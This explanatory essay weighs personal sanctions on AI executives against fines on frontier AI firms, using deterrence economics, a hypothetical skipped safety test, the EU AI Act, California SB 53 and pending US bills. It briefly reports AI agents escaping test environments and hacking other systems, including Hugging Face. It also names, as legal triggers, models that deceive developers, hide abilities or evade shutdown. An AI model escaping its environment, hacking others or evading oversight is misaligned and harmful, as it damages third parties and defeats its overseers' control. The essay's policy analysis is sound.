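# Personal sanctions on AI executives versus penalties on frontier AI firms

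## Who can be punished when an AI company cuts a safety corner

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They test their models for dangerous abilities before release, which takes time that a competitor may not be spending. A safety shortcut is a decision to skip, weaken, rush or conceal a safety measure such as this testing to save time or money. A government that wants fewer shortcuts can punish the company itself, usually with a fine (a firm-level sanction), individuals who work there (a personal sanction), or both.

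Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about the right mix of personal and corporate penalties, mostly for polluters, price-fixers and banks. In autumn 2026, US senators extended the debate to AI. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) covers a bill under which developers could face 20 years in prison. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports on another that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

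### One skipped test

In a hypothetical case, a frontier AI developer has a new model almost ready and has scheduled three weeks to test whether the model, working alone, can break into other companies' computers. Then a rival announces a similar model, and the chief executive approves release three weeks early, without the test. The head of safety objects by email. The board sees a slide that describes the safety review as complete, and engineers release the model.

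A company's safety shortcut is the same whether or not the model later causes serious damage, but outsiders are much more likely to hear about the shortcut if damage occurs.

A regulator or prosecutor who does hear about it has several possible targets:

- The company released the model and takes the revenue.
- The chief executive made the decision and knew what it left out.
- The directors on the board had the job of supervising the chief executive, and accepted a slide.
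- The head of safety objected but did not stop the release.
- The engineers carried out an instruction, possibly without knowing that a test was missing.

The sanctions differ in what they take away:

- A corporate fine takes money from the company.
- A personal fine takes money from an individual.
- Loss of pay means a cancelled bonus, or a clawback, in which the company recovers pay that the executive has already received.
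- A bar forbids a person to hold certain posts, permanently or for a set time.
- Prison takes a person's liberty, and requires a criminal conviction.

A company cannot go to prison, but it can lose its permission to operate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, says a supervisory authority might publicly name a developer that ignored safety standards, fine it, revoke its licence or shut it out of the market. It also points to a personal sanction that already exists in finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, can bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies.

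### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard way to compare sanctions is by their expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of the sanction × cost of the sanction

The modern form of the idea comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first printed in 1968. In Becker's model, people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. The model doesn't assume that criminals have a special psychology.

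Suppose the early release is worth an extra $40 million to the company, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator discovers the skipped test and wins the case. The expected penalty from a $100 million fine is then $10 million, so the company gains $30 million on average by skipping the test. To remove the profit, the regulator must raise either the fine to $400 million or the chance of a successful case to 40%.

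Raising the probability of punishment may deter more than raising its severity, although in theory the two are interchangeable. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe probability has the greater effect on behaviour, and added that none of the prominent theories explained why. If they are right about AI companies, a regulator with access to test records could achieve more than a legislature that multiplies the maximum fine by ten.

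Deterrence is weaker for safety offences in particular because the probability of being caught is low. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, a law review article on corporate punishment, observed that economists had based their picture of corporate crime on price-fixing, which is unusually easy to expose because it involves many companies. A safety violation can stay inside one firm. Its victims often do not know they are victims, and the people involved can tell themselves they made a judgement call. Coffee was writing about toxic dumps and dangerous products, but his description fits a skipped AI test well, since there is no injured party to complain until the model does some harm.

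Low odds of detection lead to what Coffee called the "deterrence trap". Suppose a company with $10 million in assets could gain $1 million illegally, with an 8% risk of getting caught. The fine would have to reach $12.5 million to cancel the expected gain. The company cannot pay that much, so raising the fine above $10 million adds no deterrence. An individual in the same position could still be imprisoned.

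The trap probably doesn't apply to frontier AI developers in the case of the skipped test, since a large developer can find $400 million. But a fine of that size only cancels the company's gain. If the aim is to make the company pay for the harm it risks, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, the rule given in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997). A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage, with a one-in-ten chance of being traced to the missing test, would then call for a fine of $200 billion. Few companies could pay that, so a fine alone becomes less effective as the accident the test is meant to prevent gets worse.

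### What else a sanction is for

Deterrence works when the chief executive runs the test because of the possible penalty. Incapacitation works by removing a person's ability to cause further harm, whether or not the threat of a penalty ever influenced them. Barring the chief executive in the invented case does both. It deters other executives, and it prevents the barred person from approving another early release even if they still believe the first one was right. A fine only deters, because the person who pays it keeps the same job.

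In September 2026, the economist Dean Baker argued in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* that society jails drunk drivers and also takes away their licences, and that AI executives deserve the same treatment (Baker, 2026). Jail serves partly to deter other drivers, while losing the licence incapacitates the offender by keeping them off the road. The parallel is limited because a company, unlike a car, keeps going without the person in charge. After its chief executive is removed, the company still has the same model, the same rival and a successor who wants to ship. To incapacitate the company itself, a regulator would have to revoke its licence or block the release, which would affect everyone who depends on its products.

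The need to compensate victims is a reason to penalise the company. If the untested model breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital needs money. A prison sentence wouldn't provide any, and the developer almost certainly has more of it than any one employee.

It is harder to decide whether public condemnation should fall on the company or on individuals. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) argues that a community can meaningfully condemn a corporation, though most people would say that condemnation belongs with individuals because a corporation feels no shame. The paper reasons that a corporation has an identity in the community distinct from that of its owners, managers and employees, and that a civil payment cannot express the community's condemnation. On this view, a conviction serves a purpose even where a civil fine of the same size would deter just as well.

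### The case for going after people

The argument for personal sanctions starts from the suspicion that corporate fines don't affect the people who make the decisions. Investors absorb the fine, the company treats it as a cost of business, and executives approach the next deadline as they did the last. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, a commentary published in *Fortune* in October, Tsetis (2026) argues that corporate penalties are often a fraction of a company's turnover and valuation and so become "just another line item". Yet executives can make billions from decisions that put them at no personal risk.

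Tsetis, who co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol, writes that being legally responsible for the product kept him awake at night, in a useful way. Managers can use a checklist to decide what to test, but personal exposure "makes you worry about what isn't on the list", he writes. He would not punish every failure, but he would punish leaders who ship a system they know poses serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. The chief executive in the skipped-test case, who has the head of safety's email in their inbox, seems a clear example.

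The evidence here is one founder's memory of one company, in an industry whose products are much easier to test than AI. Tsetis also discloses investments in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. If investors absorb corporate fines, a penalty on an executive spares them, so a shareholder could favour personal sanctions for reasons unrelated to safety, though the argument may still be right.

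*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, raises a similar suspicion by asking whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. The question is offered as a prompt for intuition, not a finding, but it suggests that the risk to a company's money may not be what drives its executives.

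A more careful version of the argument does not depend on executives being indifferent to their companies' losses. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, assume a company that pays for all the harm it causes and therefore wants its employees to be careful. But the company can punish them only mildly, by withholding their pay or by dismissing them, after which they find other jobs.

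Their worked example has an accident that costs $500,000. Its probability is 4% if the employee takes no care and 1% if the employee does, and care costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is clearly worth it, since it cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. The company sets pay so that a careful employee ends up with $30,000 on average after the cost of the effort, and pays nothing at all if an accident happens. Now add a fine of $100,000 that the state can collect and the company cannot. Wages rise a little to cover the risk, and the employee's choice flips:

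| Who can punish the employee | Average net pay with care | Average net pay without care |
|---|---|---|
| The company only, by withholding pay | $30,000 | $31,030 |
| The company, plus a state fine of $100,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 |

In the top row, the employee does better by being careless, even though they then lose their entire wage whenever an accident occurs. The fine also lowers the company's total cost per employee from $50,000 to $38,000, because the company pays for fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the company's liability by the amount of the employee's fine, so that the two together equal the harm. Where an adequate fine would exceed what a person owns or will earn, they find a case for prison, provided that its cost to society is low enough.

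### The case for going after companies

Those who favor penalizing the company accept that individuals respond to punishment, but doubt that courts are best placed to impose it. Arlen and Kraakman point out that companies are often better placed than government officials to monitor and investigate their own staff, and can sometimes judge guilt more accurately and punish at lower cost. A large corporate penalty gives them a reason to use that advantage. An AI developer that fears one can require a second signature on every release, search its logs for skipped tests, and fire a manager who faked a result. The penalty also makes the company's threats to discipline staff more believable. Investigating a colleague after the fact is expensive and embarrassing, so employees may well expect their employer not to bother, but they have less reason to expect that if the employer faces a heavy fine for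 failing to investigate.

This only works if the fine doesn't discourage a company from looking for its own violations. Looking raises the odds that a regulator learns about them, so a flat penalty can end up punishing companies for the search. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a firm can discourage monitoring for misconduct, at least in professional firms such as the accountancy partnership Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction. Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty with a substantial discount for companies that police themselves.

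Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, looks for a guilty senior manager in several corporate disasters and mostly fails to find one. After the explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven people in 2010, federal prosecutors charged two men on the rig with manslaughter, but the courts dismissed those charges. One of the men pleaded guilty to a water pollution offence, and the other was acquitted of the same charge. Neither man set BP's priorities, and the managers who set them knew little about the well. More senior people seem more responsible for the company's general approach, but they had less to do with the act that caused the explosion, and criminal law usually requires involvement in the harmful act.

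A weak ignition switch in General Motors cars probably killed 124 people, yet nobody told the company's general counsel about it during years of lawsuits and meetings. Employees jokingly called it the "GM nod" when a meeting ended with everyone agreeing that somebody should do something. Buell thinks that when responsibility is spread this widely, punishing individuals raises a problem of fairness as well as proof. He defends corporate criminal liability as a second-best way to reach bad management that individual liability misses, but admits that this claim is empirically very uncertain.

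AI may make the problem worse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, argues that no single person at the developer intends or foresees the harm an agent does. It borrows from Australian corporate law and proposes treating the company itself as having a reckless state of mind if it has a poor safety culture, no safety standards and no process for testing its product. That would require changes to both civil and criminal law.

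### Where the two sides part

The skipped-test case is easier to prosecute than the BP or General Motors cases were, because one person made the decision on a known date despite having a written warning. Small changes to the facts would make it harder. If the chief executive says only that the release date cannot slip, and a manager two levels down quietly drops the test, it becomes the kind of case Buell describes. Nothing then directly links the person who set the priority to the decision to drop the test.

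Legislators can reduce the difficulty by punishing the shortcut instead of the harm. Baker uses a comparison with drunk driving to argue that executives should answer for the damage their models cause, but the comparison better supports punishing the shortcut. A drunk driver commits an offence even without hitting anyone, and the prosecutor need not show that the driver foresaw a crash. This is possible because the law sets a clear limit for alcohol in the blood. An equivalent for AI would be a legal duty to run a specified test before release.

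Most of these writers would keep both kinds of sanction. Coffee wanted prosecutors to pursue the company and the individual together, partly because the same evidence can be used against both and each defendant has a reason to testify against the other. Arlen and Kraakman accept that individual liability alone is sometimes enough, but want corporate liability for the many cases where individuals cannot pay or the government finds it too costly to pursue them.

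The disagreement is about whether fining the company is enough to deter its chief executive. A developer facing a large fine can discipline its engineers, but only the board can discipline the chief executive. If the directors can dismiss the chief executive and would do so over a skipped test, a fine on the company may be enough of a threat. If they cannot, or if they wanted the early release just as much, the chief executive who decided to skip the test keeps the job despite the fine.

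## What AI law and pending bills provide against companies and against people

In December 2026, the main government penalties for frontier AI developers come from the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. Both laws fine the developer, which in practice is a company. The chief executive who cancelled the test in the invented case would owe nothing under either. Members of the US Congress have proposed harsher penalties, and two of their bills would allow prison sentences.

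| Law or bill | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Breaking the rules on general-purpose models, or obstructing the regulator | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing for officers |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Breaking the company's own safety framework, false statements, missing reports | None, with a good-faith exception for statements | $1 million per violation | Nothing for officers |
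| AI Agent Accountability Act (US bill) | Failing to take reasonable steps to stop an AI agent from hacking | Knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack | Criminal and civil liability | Jail, according to one sponsor |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Building superintelligence, or breaching a pause on advanced AI | None stated | "Corporate death penalty" | 20 years in prison |
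| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Breaching duties on shutdown and incident reports | None stated | $20 million a day | None stated |
| GUARD Act (US bill) | Offering chatbots that sexually exploit minors or urge them to harm themselves | Knowledge, in the version introduced | Criminal penalties | None stated |

### Europe's fines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models itself. Its power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% figure applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

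The Commission can impose the fine on a provider that breaks the relevant rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. In each case it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is a much lower standard than most serious crimes require. If skipping the test broke one of the Act's rules, the head of safety's email would be good evidence of intent, but the Commission could probably win without it by showing that a careful company would have run the test.

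The provider can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

Article 101 doesn't mention directors, officers or employees. An individual can still be a provider, because the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* covers any "natural or legal person" who develops a model and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. That would include a lone programmer who released a general-purpose model, but not the chief executive of OpenAI, because the company puts its own name on the product.

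### California's $1 million limit

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to keep commitments they write themselves. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, and the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

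The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

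If the company's framework promised the cancelled test, releasing the model without it is a violation. Calling the safety assessment complete in the published report would probably be another. Even if the attorney general found a third violation and were certain to win on all three, the company would pay at most $3 million for a release that earned it an extra $40 million.

The clause doesn't require the attorney general to prove intent or negligence, so a case is easier to win than under the European rules. However, a developer is not liable for a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

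A company can also avoid a violation by weakening its framework openly, for example by removing the test and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore deters a developer from secretly breaking a promise more than from making a weaker one. It is uncertain whether publicity alone stops a company from weakening its framework, and this probably depends on how many customers and employees read the framework.

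As in Europe, the definitions use the word "person". A frontier developer is "a person who has trained" a frontier model, or begun to. Read literally, this could be a human being, but the penalty would apply only to a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Affiliates include any person who controls the developer, so a controlling founder's income counts towards the revenue threshold, but the penalty still falls on the developer.

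The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most categories of incident require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that hacks a company and steals some data might qualify only under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, and only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

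New York's RAISE Act also relies on fines. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state attorney general could seek penalties from large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two laws about checking developers' work that California added in September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate independent organisations by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and aims to keep unregistered firms from selling audits. Outside checks affect the expected penalty by changing the probability of being caught. An auditor who asked to see the results of the missing test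 would make the shortcut harder to hide, though not before 2028.

### Why the hacking law misses AI companies

Pressure in Washington for personal liability comes largely from one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A person who did the same would face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US criminal law on hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce a criminal indictment that included a confession.

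But Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the statute doesn't clearly apply to OpenAI or its staff. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not base a charge on the current statute.

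This requirement creates a bad incentive for safety testing. A chief executive can avoid acquiring the kind of knowledge a prosecutor needs by cancelling a test that might show the model can break into other companies' computers. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks ignorance is becoming a weaker excuse, because after the second or third such hack no AI company can say it didn't know its products were capable of one. A court might accept that, but knowing that agents sometimes hack falls short of knowing that a particular agent was entering a particular computer without permission.

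Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the statute. They announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham reported that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they planned to introduce it.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026), gives the most detailed description of a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and they failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against it. Operators, who put an agent to work, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring charges, including for attempts and conspiracies.

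Under a "should have known" standard, the chief executive who cancelled the test could not plead ignorance of what the model could do if a reasonable developer would have found out, and the cancelled test would be evidence of how to find out. Before the announcement, Hawley talked about liability for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That standard is somewhat harder to prove. Recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and took it anyway, so prosecutors would need evidence such as the head of safety's email. A prison sentence for what someone merely should have known would be unusual, and defence lawyers would certainly challenge it.

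According to 葉, Murphy said that companies and their executives must be punished when their agents hack, and that executives could even go to jail. He assumes that prosecutors could charge individuals as well as the firm. The bill makes "developers" and "operators" liable, and neither term clearly covers executives. A prosecutor would still have to connect the missing safeguard to one person's decision.

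Experts disagree about whether to address this through the hacking statute. Bailey doubts that amending it would help much, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Ohm sees a place for criminal law but says the need to prove intent limits it, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. He recommends letting victims of AI hacking sue under the statute. He would add strict liability for serious physical injury or death, which means the developer pays no matter how careful it was.

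Other bills also rely on private lawsuits. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles that outsiders face in suing AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, groups of victims, and federal and state attorneys general sue over harm from AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. These bills would compensate victims, but only after harm occurs, so a company that skipped a test would pay nothing if no accident followed.

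### Prison terms and shutdown orders

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has the harshest penalties. It would prohibit anyone from building superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. A person who violates or tries to circumvent either measure could get up to 20 years in prison, and an entity would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar liken the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

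Both kinds of penalty would incapacitate as well as deter. Dissolution would stop the company from continuing under a new chief executive. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a successor firm couldn't buy the model and carry on.

But the offence is building the system, so a developer would be guilty however many safety tests it had run. The prison terms apply to breaches of the pauses and prohibitions, and nothing in the sponsors' summary indicates that they would extend to the safety rules the agency writes later. If they do not, a company that skipped a required test after the pause ended might face a lesser penalty, or none until the agency created one.

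The bill would also apply beyond executives. Any "person" can commit the offence, so an engineer who worked on a banned model would risk the same maximum penalty as the chief executive who ordered it. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September 2026, described the bill as forthcoming.

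Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, take a narrower approach in their AI Kill Switch Act, which would penalise companies. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to report incidents and build a way to shut down or slow their models. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it if, for example, a model hid its abilities, evaded a shutdown order, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

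Violations could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that ignored an order for three weeks might therefore owe $420 million, slightly more than the $400 million fine needed to make the early release unprofitable at a 10% chance of detection. The government would also notice immediately, so the expected penalty would be close to the full amount. A daily fine would work much better against this kind of open defiance than against someone quietly dropping a test once, and the duties that Politico describes don't include running such a test.

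A separate Hawley bill comes closer to the missing test. It would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic co-sponsor, urged colleagues at the September hearing to support it, according to Roll Call.

The GUARD Act is about children and chatbots, not frontier testing, but it has advanced further than most AI bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or commit violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. According to a summary from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, the bill as introduced limits its new crimes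 to companies that act "knowingly".

Under a bill like this, a court can convict the company without sending anyone to prison, so criminal liability does not necessarily threaten executives.

### Promises and enforcement so far

President Trump has preferred commitments to penalties. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They accepted that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and listed "layers of controls and audits" that companies should have. Trump called the document "morally binding". LaCasse calls the testing it sets out voluntary. At the hearing the next day, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Congress had to make sure such commitments were "not just empty declarations".

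The signatures might still have some legal effect. Ohm suggested using the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive trade practices against AI companies, and a firm that publicly promised audits but never did them would be an easier target for a deception case. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, though a case under it would be against the company, even though executives signed the commitment.

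By July, the White House had also restricted new releases by OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks, according to Politico. Blocking a model's release costs the company revenue and prevents harm from the model's public use, without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. It also gives the company a reason to resolve the government's concerns quickly.

In Congress, Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called the company's conduct "reckless", LaCasse reported. Hawley also invited Altman to the September hearing, but Altman declined.

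California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

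The reported targets in California and Brussels are companies. An investigation under the AI Act couldn't lead to a fine for either firm's chief executive, because Article 101 only allows fines on providers. A fine on the companies is also uncertain. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act.

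## Who pays a fine imposed on an AI company

If the European Commission fines Anthropic, the company pays, and the loss then passes to its shareholders, lenders, staff or customers. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up bearing the cost of a fine. Anthropic is a useful example because it sells little besides AI and had to disclose its finances before listing its shares in November 2026.

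### Eight minutes of revenue, or eleven days

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September, which is about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in about eight minutes. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate is about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

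The EU's 3% cap applies to revenue in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters figures in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. A fine imposed in December 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, which Anthropic now takes in within 18 hours.

An investigation that opens this month is unlikely to end before January, and by then the maximum fine should be much higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Another $17 billion quarter would bring the year to about $50 billion. If the law refers to revenue in the year before the decision, the maximum would rise to about $1.5 billion on January 1. The maximum would still lag behind the company's actual size for as long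 as revenue kept growing.

| Fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take it in | Cost to an owner of 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $14,000 |
| EU maximum on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours | $2 million |
| EU maximum on an estimated $50 billion for 2026 | $1.5 billion | 8 days | $21 million |
| 3% of four quarters like the third | $2 billion | 11 days | $29 million |

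Measuring a fine in days of revenue understates its burden, because Anthropic spends most of its revenue on computing. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A $2 billion fine would be about twice the second-quarter profit.

Anthropic could still pay the fine easily. Before it went public, it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It then raised another $107.3 billion by selling shares (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Most of the cash available to pay the fine came from investors.

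### Who is poorer afterwards

Shareholders bear the loss first. A $2 billion fine makes a company worth about $2 billion less. That is 0.1% of the roughly $2 trillion at which the stock market valued Anthropic on its first day, so someone with $10,000 in Anthropic shares would lose about $10.

The shareholders who bear a fine are often not the people responsible for the wrongdoing. A pension fund that bought shares on 19 November would help pay for anything Anthropic did wrong in July, unless the share price already reflected the risk. An investor who sold before news of the fine would pay nothing. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the co-founders' combined stake at about 10% of the company, so others would bear around 90% of the loss. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, into which the company put 5% of its shares, would bear about $100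 million of a $2 billion fine, more than three times as much as the chief executive.

Lenders receive fixed payments, so they lose only if the fine makes the company less likely to repay them, which it wouldn't for Anthropic. A financially weaker developer might hope to borrow the money or pay in instalments, but Coffee doubted that banks would lend much to a recently convicted company, because lawsuits from victims tend to follow a conviction.

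Staff lose if the company saves money by cutting jobs or bonuses, and Anthropic's contracts limit what else it could cut. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Dina reports that an earlier draft of its prospectus listed $518 billion of such spending, about 80% of which the company couldn't cancel or had to pay for regardless of how much it used. If a fine forced Anthropic to economise, it would have to cut spending it had not already promised, which could include safety research. A $2 billion fine is far too small to cause this, but a $100 billion fine might.

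Customers are unlikely to pay for a single fine. It doesn't change the cost of serving the next customer, so it gives the company no new reason to raise prices, and competition is pushing prices down anyway. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But if a company expects to pay for accidents repeatedly, the payments become a regular cost of the product. Polinsky and Shavell want customers to pay that cost through higher prices, so that they buy less of a dangerous product.

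Coffee used the word "overspill" for corporate penalties that fall on people who did nothing wrong. He thought moderate fines fail to deter, while severe ones pass through the company to relatively blameless people. He expected judges to recognize this and avoid imposing the largest fines. If he was right, the statutory maximum overstates what a company should expect to pay.

### What reaches the chief executive

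A fine on an AI company can affect the person who approved the conduct that led to it by lowering the value of their shares, reducing their bonus or putting their job at risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned about 1.4% of the company before the share sale, according to Lichtenberg. His part of a $2 billion fine would be about $29 million. If the company is worth $2 trillion, his stake is worth about $28 billion, so he too would lose 0.1% of its value. He and the other co-founders have promised to give away most of their fortunes, so some of the $29 million would otherwise have gone to good causes.

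Such a fine may still influence a chief executive who owns 1.4% of the company, because he also receives only 1.4% of what the company gains from a shortcut. In the invented case of the skipped test, early release is worth $40 million to the company and $560,000 to him. A 10% chance of a $400 million fine has an expected cost to him of $560,000 as well. Neither the size of his stake nor the size of his fortune changes whether the gain exceeds the expected cost. If shares were all that mattered, a fine that made the shortcut unprofitable for the company would make it unprofitable for him too.

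The stake matters when the executive gets something from the shortcut that other shareholders don't, such as a bonus for meeting the release date or the satisfaction of beating a rival. The executive then has a reason to skip the test whenever

private benefit > ownership share × (expected fine − company's gain)

If the regulator sets the fine at $1.4 billion, the expected fine is $140 million, which exceeds the company's gain by $100 million. Skipping the test is then clearly bad for shareholders, but it costs a 1.4% owner only $1.4 million. Someone with $28 billion could easily think being first is worth more than that. A hired manager with 0.01% of the shares would lose $10,000, which a small bonus would outweigh.

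A regulator can respond with a larger fine. If being first is worth $10 million to the chief executive, the fine has to reach about $7.5 billion, several times the EU's maximum, before the executive's loss through a 1.4% stake outweighs that benefit. A personal penalty of slightly more than $105 million, with the same 10% chance of being imposed, would also cancel the $10 million and the executive's part of the company's gain. So executives may care about their company's losses and still bear too small a share of them to be deterred.

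The board decides whether a fine lowers an executive's bonus. Boards sometimes base bonuses on "adjusted" profit, which excludes unusual costs, and a fine is easy to classify as one. Dismissal would hurt the executive more, though a dismissed founder keeps the shares they already own. The investors who bear most of a fine also can't always force a dismissal. At Anthropic, for example, a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

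### When the harm is bigger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay everything it owes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that this makes people careless because they weigh a precaution against what they could lose, which is less than the harm they could do.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the idea to AI developers and illustrates the scale of possible damage with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic could just about pay for a disaster on Katrina's scale, but the cost of a pandemic would be eight times the company's value.

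Suppose a safety measure costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand. The measure is worth $1.6 billion to society, so the company ought to buy it. But the company can lose at most its own value of $2 trillion, so the measure is worth only $200 million to its shareholders. Shareholders therefore do better if the company doesn't buy it, even if the law makes the company liable for all the harm it causes.

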